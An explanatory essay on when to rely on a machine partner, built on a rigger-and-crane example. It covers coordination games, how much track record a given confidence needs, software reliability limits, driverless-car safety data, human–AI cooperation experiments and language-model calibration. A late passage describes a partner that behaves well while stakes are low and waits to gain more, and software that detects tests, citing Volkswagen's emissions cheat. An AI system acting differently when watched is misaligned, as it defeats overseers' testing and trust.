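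The trouble comes from exchanging acknowledgements without an agreed end. Suppose the rule is that the rigger sends one message and commits, and that the crane, if it receives the message, commits without replying. The rigger is 99% confident that the message arrived, and a crane that has received it is certain that the rigger will commit. Both confidence levels are above 0.9, so both parties commit. If the rigger must also wait for one acknowledgement, both can still commit, but two messages have to arrive, so the success rate drops from 99% to about 98%. The extra message also moves the remaining doubt from the rigger to the crane, because whoever sends the last message may end up committing alone. It makes sense for the party with less to lose to send the last message.

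### When near-certainty is enough

In 1989, the economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet explained what separates the exchanges that work from those that don't. There is *common p-belief* in something if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on without end. Monderer and Samet found a test that avoids checking this endless list item by item. An event is *p-evident* if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. There is common p-belief that the load is ready if a p-evident event has occurred that makes everyone believe, with probability at least p, that the load is ready.

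When the single message arrives, the crane is certain that it has arrived and the rigger is 99% sure, so its arrival is a 0.99-evident event. Both also know that the load is ready, so its readiness is common 0.99-belief. In the email game, the level of common belief never quite reaches one half, however many messages get through. This is because common p-belief requires every belief in the list to hold with probability at least p, and somewhere down the list is a party who thinks that its own last message was probably lost.

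Near-certainty is therefore enough when it extends through every layer of belief. If p is at least the required confidence, both parties can commit in equilibrium, almost as they would if everything were known. Both holding is still an equilibrium too, so common p-belief makes the better outcome possible without guaranteeing it. A horn across the yard that both parties hear, and know the other can hear, supplies all the layers at once, which a private message cannot do however clear it is. Both parties also need to act on the same signal, as the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen showed, when one crew obeyed a controller and the other obeyed an automatic warning.

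A single p is too simple if the parties have different stakes. Maor and Solan (2018), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which neither player knows how much the other cares about future payoffs. The endless list of beliefs again reduces to a few conditions. To cooperate throughout, a player must be patient enough and must think it sufficiently likely that the other will cooperate. For the arrangement to be stable, a player who refuses must also think it sufficiently likely that the other will refuse. The probability required depends on the player's own patience, because a patient player loses more if cooperation never starts. By the same logic, a rigger who could lose 9 needs a confidence of 0.9, while a crane that could lose 1 needs 0.5.

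Maor and Solan also asked whether *almost* complete information leads to almost as much cooperation as complete information. They found that it does in every game they considered under one natural definition of "almost", but under another it does so for the prisoner's dilemma and certain other games but not in general. It would therefore be risky to assume that a small gap in what the parties know about each other has only a small effect on what they do.

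### When the parties read the stakes slightly differently

Even a tiny disagreement about the stakes can determine which of the two equilibria the parties reach. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme proved this in 1993 for what they called *global games*, in which each party gets its own slightly inaccurate reading of the payoffs.

Suppose a storm may be coming, and each party has its own forecast, with a small error, of v, the value of holding. L is 9 and G is 1. By the rule with a fallback, whatever the other party does, holding is best if v is above 1 and committing is best if v is below −9. If v is between −9 and 1 and both parties knew it exactly, it would be an equilibrium for both to commit, and also for both to hold.

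When forecasts are private, the parties' choices in the middle range can be worked out from its two ends. A party whose forecast is just under 1 would need to be almost certain that its partner will commit before committing itself. The partner's forecast is about as likely to be higher as lower, and a partner with a forecast above 1 will hold, so the first party holds too. A party with a slightly lower forecast has to allow for this, so it also holds, and the same reasoning applies to lower and lower forecasts as long as the required confidence is above one half. With these payoffs the required confidence is (9 + v)/10, which reaches one half at v = −4. Similar reasoning works upward from −9, where parties start out committing, and stops at the same point. So each party commits if its forecast is below −4 and holds if it is above. This selects the risk-dominant equilibrium at every value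 of v. In the original lift v = 0, so both parties hold.

Better instruments do not help, because the result holds as the forecasting errors shrink towards zero and vanishes only when they are exactly zero. However, it rests on strong assumptions. There must be two parties with two moves each, their errors must be independent, and v must be able to fall anywhere in a continuous range that includes both extremes, without which the reasoning could not begin. Both parties must also know how the forecasts arise and follow the argument to its end. Morris and Shin later showed that a shared forecast restores both equilibria if it is precise enough compared with the private ones. This suggests that showing both parties the same forecast on a shared display may do more for the lift than giving each a better forecast of its own.

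### Three conditions at 95%

Return to L = 9 and v = 0, where the required confidence is 0.9. The rigger has asked the crane to lift and now has to decide whether to release the restraint. The crane will do its part if the request arrived, if the crane is able to make this lift, and if its software expects the rigger to commit. The rigger gives each of these a probability of 0.95 and treats them as independent. The chance that all three are true is

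0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857,

so the rigger should hold, even though each condition taken alone would pass. Committing would lose about 0.43 on average. To reach 0.9, the rigger would need about 0.966 for each condition, or 0.997 for one of them if the other two stayed at 0.95.

The joint probability depends on the assumption that the three kinds of failure are independent. If one fault, such as a bad radio link, caused all three, the probability could be as high as 0.95, and the rigger should commit. If the failures never happened together, it would be 0.85.

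The third condition is the least secure. Suppose the crane's software requires the same confidence and assigns the same three probabilities to the rigger. It will also calculate 0.857 and hold. The rigger's figure of 0.95 for what the crane expects would then be badly wrong, and the true chance of a joint lift would be zero. An agreed rule that both commit whenever a request gets through would remove this condition. The other two together give 0.9025, which is just enough to commit.

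Inspecting the crane's software is another way to find out what it expects, and has no real equivalent with a human partner. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, analysed when this helps. In their example, an investor can lend $100,000 to a robot. If the robot cooperates, the investor and the robot's owner each gain $20,000. If it steals the money, the investor loses $100,000 and the owner gains $100,000. The investor therefore needs to be at least 100/120, or about 83%, confident that the robot will cooperate. For a fee, the investor can test the robot and learn how often it cooperates, though not what it will do this time. The owner then does best to build a robot that cooperates just often enough to pass. With that robot, the investor would only break even on average before paying the fee, and so refuses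 to deal at all.

Kovařík and colleagues proved that this kind of inspection can help both sides in some games that combine trust with coordination. It seems more likely to help with the lift than with the loan, because a crane gains nothing when the rigger commits alone, so its designers have no incentive to aim for the lowest reliability that would pass.

### How people handle beliefs about beliefs

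Few people would reason through a hundred layers of belief, but common p-belief might still describe what they do. Krafft and colleagues tested this on data that the psychologist Kyle Thomas and colleagues published in 2014. Participants read a story in which a butcher and a baker can each earn 1 by working alone. On some days they can earn 1.1 each by making hot dogs together, but anyone who tries this alone earns nothing. Compared with working alone, the possible gain is 0.1 and the possible loss is 1, so the required confidence is about 0.91, close to the rigger's.

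All the participants learned that it was a good day for hot dogs, but they differed in what they knew about their partner's knowledge. The first group did not know whether the partner knew. The second learned that the partner knew but was unaware that *they* knew. The third group's uncertainty was one layer further up. The fourth heard the price over a public loudspeaker. The first group tried to cooperate least often and the fourth most often, while the middle two tried about equally often. Common p-belief predicts this similarity, since the same amount of doubt weakens the whole list of beliefs about each other's beliefs, whichever layer it occurs in. Models in which people reason through a fixed number of layers could not reproduce the similarity while also fitting the results for the first and fourth groups.

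In the best-fitting model, however, people cooperated with a probability equal to their level of common p-belief, so someone at 0.6 would cooperate about 60% of the time. A fully rational player would instead switch from never cooperating to always cooperating at the required confidence. In the original two-player experiments, people also behaved much the same whatever the payoffs were. This fits poorly with the rigger's rule, in which the required confidence depends only on the payoffs.

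Krafft and colleagues call their findings suggestive. They had only four average rates to fit, held out no data for testing, and chose one setting and one reading of the story partly because these fitted better. They also simulated a machine that used the model to predict its human partner. It did well whether the required confidence was low or high, whereas two simpler rules each did well in only one case. But the "human partners" were recorded choices from people who had been told about a butcher or a baker, and none of them was deciding whether to rely on a machine.

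### Stag hunts between people and machines

Few experiments seem to have had people play a stag hunt with a machine, and the earliest mostly examined something other than trust. In *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008), people hunted in a grid maze alongside a computer player. A rabbit was worth ten points to whoever caught it, and a stag was worth twenty to each hunter but took both to corner. Leaving aside the chase, the required confidence that the other player will hunt the stag is one half. The purpose was to infer from people's moves how many layers deep they were reasoning about the computer's strategy.

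*Social contracts and human–computer interaction with simulated adapting agents* (Craig, Asher and colleagues, 2013) compared a computer player that learned from its gains and losses with players that followed fixed strategies, such as always hunting the stag or always hunting the hare. A later article on this line of research, *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making*, reports that people took significantly longer to move against the learning player and may have been trying to steer it towards the stag. This fits the idea that people think more about a partner who is also deciding than about one with fixed habits, but it does not show whether they relied on the learning player more or less.

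The most relevant evidence comes from *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025). Participants played five games for money, and in some of them a language model made the other person's decisions. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), which appears to be an earlier version of the study, lists a stag hunt among the five. In every game, people's choices led to lower payoffs when they faced the AI than when they faced a human. A press account, PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026), reports that participants in the stag hunt expected the AI not to cooperate and leaned towards the hare. The AI in fact tended to cooperate, so participants trusted it too little, which lowered payoffs in the way the theory describes.

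Another of the five games was a purer test of coordination. Each player named one of five planets, and both earned 5 if they chose the same one and 2 if they did not. PsyPost reports that the AI often failed to pick the planet people expected. A partner can thus be willing to coordinate but bad at guessing what the other party will do. In both games, unlike with most cranes, a person stood to receive what the AI earned.

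*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulates the "humans" in its stag hunt with a standard model of human attitudes to risk, so the game is not another such experiment, despite the paper's title.

### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

There is much more research on prisoner's dilemmas. A prisoner's dilemma is not a coordination game when it is played once by people who care only about their own payoffs, because defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the partner does. It can become one if the partners will meet again, because someone who defects now may lose the partner's cooperation later.

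Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, ran an experiment of this kind with 234 people, most of whom played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In each round, each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average.

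A player in the repeated game can choose between two simple strategies: always defecting, or cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting for good. Against a partner who follows the cooperative strategy, cooperating earns 150 points on average and defecting earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating earns 68 and defecting earns 85. The possible gain from cooperating is 45 and the possible loss is 17, so the required confidence is 17/62, or about 0.27. This makes the repeated game a kind of stag hunt, but one in which cooperation is risk-dominant. People who cooperate readily when the required confidence is 0.27 may not do so when it is 0.9.

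When people could chat with their partner before every round, they cooperated in 85% of rounds with the AI and in 76% with another person. The difference of 8.4 percentage points was borderline significant (p = 0.051), and in the last three of the seven games it shrank to 3.0 points, which could easily be chance. The partner may not explain the whole difference, because the sessions with the AI took place in Lancaster and allowed 120 seconds for each chat, while those with a human partner took place in Birmingham and allowed 40. Read cautiously, the results suggest that people who could talk to the AI cooperated with it at least about as much as with a person.

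Communication had a much larger effect. Without chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds, and a single chat at the start of each game raised this to 84%. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. The sessions without chat were also in Birmingham, so location could explain part of the gap, though hardly all of it. The AI opened nearly every game by cooperating, and when cooperation broke down in the sessions without chat, the person had defected first 99.6% of the time. Anwar and Georgalos did not ask people what they expected the AI to do, so it isn't clear whether they doubted it or were exploiting it. In a stag hunt, only doubt could explain defecting first, because a player gains nothing by letting down a partner who commits.

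People also seemed to use different strategies with the two kinds of partner. With a human, the most common strategy was to copy the partner's last move, which an estimated 40% of players did. With the AI, that estimate was zero, and 40% appeared to cooperate no matter what. If this is right, people may be slower to stop cooperating with a machine that defects than with a human who does. The evidence is thin, though, because the strategies can be told apart only after someone has defected, which was the case in just 16% of rounds with the AI.

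Other studies have found a *machine penalty*, in which people cooperate less with machines than with one another. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,152 participants, who exchanged messages with their partners before playing. People cooperated with AI agents designed to be fair about as much as with other people, but less with agents designed to be selfish or always cooperative. According to the published version, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, each participant played ten rounds with a new partner every time, so there was no ongoing relationship to protect. Culture may also matter. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared about 600 people in Japan with about 600 in the United States in one-off games. The Americans cooperated less with AI than with humans, while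 people in Japan treated the two alike.

Even a one-off prisoner's dilemma can become a coordination problem if the players care somewhat about each other's payoffs. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) shows that the game can have one equilibrium in which everyone cooperates and another in which nobody does. This can happen when players do not know how much the other cares and the fear of being let down outweighs the temptation to defect. Cooperation can then collapse if players doubt their estimates of each other strongly enough, even when the estimates themselves would support it.

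When people deal with a machine, it is not obvious whose payoff they might care about. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, a project by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, people decided how much money to send to a machine, and they gave almost twice as much when a real person collected its earnings. Experiments differ in who, if anyone, receives the machine's earnings, which makes their results hard to compare. This would matter less in the lift, where both parties already want the same outcome for their own sake.

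### A public goods experiment

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pot, which is then increased and shared equally. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had 236 people play ten rounds in groups of three humans and one computer program. They labelled the program as either a human or an AI, and it gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. Each player had 100 tokens a round, and the pot grew by half before being split four ways, so a token paid in returned only 0.375 to the person who gave it. In any single round, keeping everything therefore earns a player the most money, and unlike in a coordination game, no level of confidence that the others will give changes that.

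The label made no detectable difference to people's contributions. A test that Mutzner and colleagues added after registering their plan found that the average contributions in the two conditions were equivalent to within 5 tokens. More surprisingly, the program's behaviour had no significant effect either. The amounts that a person and the rest of the group had given in the previous round did predict that person's contribution. The analysis controlled for the group's earlier contributions, which presumably include the program's, so it may have hidden some of the program's influence.

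The players saw only the group's total, and Mutzner and colleagues think this is probably why the label did not matter. A program that gave nothing was hard to distinguish from a stingy human. The rigger has only one partner, the crane, and sees exactly what it did, so the rigger would notice if it failed to take the weight even once.

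## How much track record a given confidence needs

Once the rigger knows the required confidence, they need to compare it with an estimate of the crane's reliability. The obvious source for that estimate is the crane's past lifts. The number of lifts needed depends on the required confidence and on how much risk the rigger will accept of being misled by a lucky run.

Suppose the crane has lifted n times without failing. If its reliability is R and the lifts are independent, the chance of such a run is Rⁿ. A common standard is to ask for a run so long that a crane with a reliability of R or less would have at most a 5% chance of achieving it. Setting Rⁿ = 0.05 and solving for n gives

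n = ln 0.05 / ln R.

For R = 0.9 this comes to 28.4, so the crane needs 29 lifts without a failure. When the failure rate f = 1 − R is small, ln R is close to −f, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n is about 3/f. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Conversely, after n trials without a failure, one can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

"At the 95% level" means that an inadequate crane has a 5% chance of passing the test, not that a crane that passes is 95% likely to be good enough. Suppose only one crane in 100 on the market is good enough, and each of the others has a 5% chance of passing. About five inadequate cranes will then pass for every good one.

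### The Bayesian estimate

A Bayesian estimate starts from a *prior*, which assigns probabilities to the possible reliabilities before the first lift. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n successes without a failure, the weight on each reliability r is proportional to rⁿ, and the average reliability is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This average is the probability that the next lift will succeed. It reaches 0.999 after 998 lifts without a failure, about a third of the number the 95% standard requires.

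| Required confidence | 95% level, no failures | 95% level, one failure | Bayesian mean, no failures | Bayesian mean, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 46 | 8 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 98 | 198 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 998 | 1,998 |

The two standards differ because one is an average and the other is a cautious lower limit. The use of Bayesian methods has little to do with the gap. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would need 2,994 lifts to be 95% sure that the reliability exceeds 0.999, almost the same number as in the first column. After 998 lifts, the Bayesian would be only 63% sure.

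The average is the right figure for a rigger deciding about a single lift. The expected value of committing, pG − (1 − p)L, depends on the crane's possible reliabilities only through their average, so doubt about the exact reliability is no extra reason to hold. The lower limit suits an authority approving the crane for 10,000 lifts. After 998 lifts without a failure, the average implies about 10 failures in those 10,000, but there is about a 5% chance that the true rate is above three in 1,000, which would mean 30 failures or more. All the lifts share the same unknown reliability, so a mistake about it does not average out. An authority that could not tolerate 30 failures should use the lower limit, especially if other people would bear the losses.

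The stricter standard also avoids arguments about the prior. With a uniform prior, a crane that has never lifted anything has an expected reliability of 0.5, which would allow a rigger to commit at L = 1 without any evidence.

Each failure increases the number of trials required under both standards. Under the Bayesian mean, it adds 1/f trials, or 1,000 for a required confidence of 0.999. Under the 95% standard, the first failure raises the total from 2,995 to 4,742. Testers should decide beforehand how many failures to allow, because if they plan for none and extend the test only when one occurs, a crane with a reliability of exactly 0.999 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

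However, a single failure does not prove that a crane is bad. A crane with a reliability of 0.9995, which fails half as often as the limit allows, still has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 lifts. A modest record can also be hard to interpret. If a crane completes 95 of its first 100 lifts, its Bayesian mean is 0.94, but the record supports slightly less than 0.9 at the 95% level. At L = 9, the rigger can therefore commit based on the mean but not under the stricter 95% standard.

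### Software that should almost never fail

For the most critical systems, the required track record is too long to collect. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control program that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a program would run for about 10 billion hours between failures on average. Observing one failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

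Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to try to predict final reliability from the rate of improvement as testers corrected faults. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing. Progress slows because the common faults show up early and the remaining ones are rare. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a military-style command and control system in which the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

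Redundancy is another possible way around the limit. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, cited by Butler and Finelli, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that an input that is hard for one team to handle tends to be hard for the others.

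Ordinary testing also cannot establish that software versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, while two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Testers who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. A site manager who keeps a backup crane with a different maker's software would face the same problem.

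Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by Bayesian reasoning. An observer with no prior knowledge who sees a program run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. Even odds of surviving a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of testing. Strong prior beliefs can shorten the testing, but then the confidence comes almost entirely from those beliefs. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of surviving a million must more or less believe beforehand that the program will last that long.

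Systems this reliable may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But it is hard to know beforehand that a system is this reliable, because only long service by many copies can establish such a record.

### How far must a driverless car drive?

Road deaths are a less extreme case, since people have accepted a known rate of them. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) treated each mile as a trial. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, automated vehicles would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to support the claim that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to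 cover that distance.

Even then, the cars would have to be much safer than people to have a good chance of passing. Cars with half the human death rate would get through 275 million miles without a death only 22% of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore also considered records that include deaths. If the cars' death rate were close to the human one, measuring it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Cars that were 20% safer would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement at the 95% confidence level, and cars that were 5% safer would need 215 billion. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same kind of test with no injuries would take only 3.9 million miles.

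The distances now look more achievable. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. Over the 220.6 million miles driven up to March, it reports 47 fewer such crashes, a reduction of 94%, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance alone.

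Deaths are still a separate question. The 275 million miles would have to be free of deaths, and Waymo's page on the March data doesn't compare fatal crashes separately because the company considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. The figures for serious injuries are relevant, but inferring a death rate from them assumes that deaths make up the same share of serious crashes as they do for human drivers. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how well the simulation matches real traffic.

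Waymo's results by city illustrate the rule of three. Up to March, it had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in Atlanta, Austin or Los Angeles. At the human rates given on its page, the same mileage would have produced about 1.2 such crashes in Atlanta, 2.7 in Austin and 7.8 in Los Angeles. If Waymo's cars were only as safe as people, the chance of a clean record would have been 29% in Atlanta, 7% in Austin and well under 0.1% in Los Angeles. So a record of zero is strong evidence that the cars are safer than people only where human drivers would be expected to have at least three crashes over the same mileage.

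The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, provides some independent confirmation. It compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, it reports 68% fewer crashes per mile overall and 81% fewer injury crashes. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

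### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock calculated their distances on the assumption that nobody knows anything about the cars except how far they have driven. In an online discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defended the calculation on this condition and on the assumption that neither the system nor its use changes. Assessors normally know more. They may have inspected the design, tested the parts or seen earlier products from the same maker. Turning this knowledge into a full prior is difficult, because a small and rather arbitrary choice about the prior's shape can greatly change the answer.

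In *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Strigini, Littlewood and others at City, University of London helped to develop, the assessor states only one or two beliefs that they can defend. The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among those that fit these beliefs.

Suppose an assessor has studied the crane and is 90% sure that it fails at most once in 10,000 lifts, but will not say more. The target is at most one failure in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly one in 10,000, the highest rate that this belief allows. The other 10% goes just above one in 1,000, because an inadequate crane that only barely misses the target is the hardest to detect. After n lifts without a failure, the odds that the crane meets the target are

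9 × (0.9999 / 0.999)ⁿ.

The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after 830 lifts, compared with 2,995 without the prior belief. By the same calculation, someone 90% sure that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate would need about 76 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

The method does not always save work. An assessor who is only 50% sure that the crane fails at most once in 10,000 lifts needs 3,270 lifts, more than the plain test requires. If the assessor is 90% sure only that the crane fails at most once in 1,000, no record will raise that figure. The least favourable prior then puts the good and bad cranes just on either side of the target, so close together that the assessor can't tell them apart after any number of lifts. To benefit from a failure-free record, the assessor needs some reason to think that the crane is considerably better than the target.

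That reason is often hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini applied the formula for the Bayesian mean to a development method that had produced only adequate systems. Ten adequate systems in a row support a prior belief of about 92% that the next one will be adequate, but each of those ten would itself need a long record to count as adequate. Conservative Bayesian inference is a fair reply to the claim that mileage is the only evidence available, but it cannot supply the other evidence.

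### When a good record does not carry over

All these counts assume that past trials resemble the next one and that each adds new information. If either assumption fails, a rigger may have reason to be much less than 0.999 confident in a crane's next lift, even after 3,000 lifts without a failure.

Suppose it made those lifts over 100 days, at 30 a day, and the main danger is a badly calibrated load sensor. The crew calibrates the sensor each morning, and a bad calibration would make every lift that day fail. The record then contains only 100 independent trials, not 3,000. The rule of three limits the share of bad days to about 3%, which supports a reliability of about 0.97. More lifts on the same days would not help, so the rigger needs lifts from more mornings, and preferably from other sites and crews. Records of near misses would also help, because near misses that cluster on certain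 days would show that the lifts are not independent.

After a software update, the existing track record describes only the old version. Even a correction can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad correction could make the program. They see no sure way to rule this out except to run the new version for a long time. Waymo's published figures combine all the versions it has used, partly because separate figures for each would be less precise. Waymo relies on other checks before it releases each new version.

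Starting again from zero after every update would usually be too strict. If 20 earlier updates have done no harm, the formula for the Bayesian mean gives a 21/22 chance that the next will also be harmless. Suppose the crane's reliability is 0.999 after a harmless update and 0.9 after a harmful one. The rigger's estimate is then about 0.9945, which is enough for any L up to about 180 but not for 999. A clear account of what the update changed or a rerun of difficult past lifts in simulation could improve the estimate.

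Easy cases may dominate the record. If one lift in ten takes place in gusts, a run of 299 lifts contains about 30 gusty ones. If none fail, the full run supports 0.99 for the usual mix of weather, but the gusty lifts alone support only 0.9. Supporting 0.99 in gusts would take 299 gusty lifts, or almost 3,000 lifts in the usual mix of weather. Testing in gusts on purpose and counting those lifts separately is much quicker. Similarly, Waymo's results cover surface streets in cities without significant snow, so they provide little evidence about motorways or winter roads. The cars can also ask remote staff for help in unusual situations, so the record reflects the combined performance of the cars and the staff.

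An engineer can test a mechanical part under a heavier load than it will meet in use and assume it will cope with lighter ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this reasoning seldom works for software, which tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than under general stress. A crane controller that handles strong gusts could still mishandle a light breeze during a sensor restart. Tests should therefore include ordinary conditions in realistic proportions as well as the hard cases.

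A partner may also behave differently when more is at stake, even without bad intent. Suppose the crane's software puts the chance that the rigger will release the restraint at 0.8. With a light load, the crane would lose 1 by committing alone, so it needs a confidence of 0.5 and commits every time. With a heavy load, it would lose 9, so it needs 0.9 and holds every time. The rigger could not learn this from thousands of successful light lifts. A partner that gains from letting the rigger down is more dangerous, because it has a reason to behave well while little is at stake and wait for a chance to gain more.

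A longer record of the same kind cannot settle this doubt. The rigger could ask to see the software's threshold and how its designers score each outcome, or try heavy loads with a safety line that the software cannot detect, so that it weighs the outcomes as usual while the rigger risks less. The software must not be able to distinguish the trial from ordinary work. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only then, so the cars passed for years. Researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

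## Weighing a machine's stated confidence against one's own judgement

A track record gives one success rate for many lifts, but the rigger has to decide about one lift at a time. Many systems also report an estimated probability of being right in each case. This *stated confidence* is *calibrated* if the system is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90%, and likewise for every other figure.

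Suppose the crane's software states the probability of success before each of 1,000 lifts, and the site manager records what happens.

| Stated confidence | Lifts | Successes | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 475 | 0.95 |
| 0.96 | 300 | 255 | 0.85 |
| 0.92 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 |

The crane is over-confident, with an average stated confidence of almost 97% and an accuracy of 87%. Its *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated and actual success rates weighted by the number of cases, is about 0.10. Its higher confidence figures still go with higher success rates, so they partly separate successes from failures. Researchers call this *discrimination* and often measure it with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The crane's AUROC is 0.72, where 0.5 means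 the signal carries no information and 1 means perfect separation.

With L = 9, all three stated figures are above the required 0.9. A rigger who believes them commits every time and loses 300 over the 1,000 lifts. A rigger who has seen the table commits only when the software states 0.99, and gains 250. If the software had stated 0.87 before every lift, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but the rigger would have held every time and gained nothing. So a miscalibrated signal can be more useful than a calibrated one to a rigger who has the table.

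Many studies report the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so a poor score may not show which of them is the problem. The software in the table scores 0.118, slightly worse than the 0.113 it would get by always stating 0.87, although the figures in the table are more useful to the rigger than a constant figure would be.

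### How well current language models are calibrated

Language models are over-confident on average, especially on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. On easy tests they were mostly under-confident.

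The researchers varied the difficulty without changing the subject by asking the models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and age would die, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probabilities came from official life tables. For guesses within one year, the models stated 34% on average when the true figure was about 10%. People show the same pattern. Michael and colleagues say the simplest explanation is that difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence. If a crane's software behaves this way, its stated confidence will be least reliable in the gusts where the rigger most needs it. The five models that their makers marketed as reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.04 on these questions, compared with 0.15 for the other six.

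Newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105 despite getting only 70.5% right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A single volunteer is weak evidence about people in general, but the result shows that a less accurate judge can score about as well as a more accurate one by knowing when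 it is likely to be wrong.

A model can be well calibrated on one task and not on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% when reading values off charts and was right 97.1% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was equally accurate but stated only 89.3%. A harder test required the models to find and connect facts in a folder of mostly irrelevant financial documents. Both models' accuracy fell to about 78% or 79%, and Sánchez reports that their stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This evidence is limited because the harder test had only 41 invented questions, and an audit found that several of the paper's conclusions depended on how its software graded the answers.

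The largest gap between stated confidence and actual success comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 problems, mostly because somebody had already solved them or the wording was faulty. The model's stated chance of success averaged 62% for the remaining 87, but it solved nine, or 10%.

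| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

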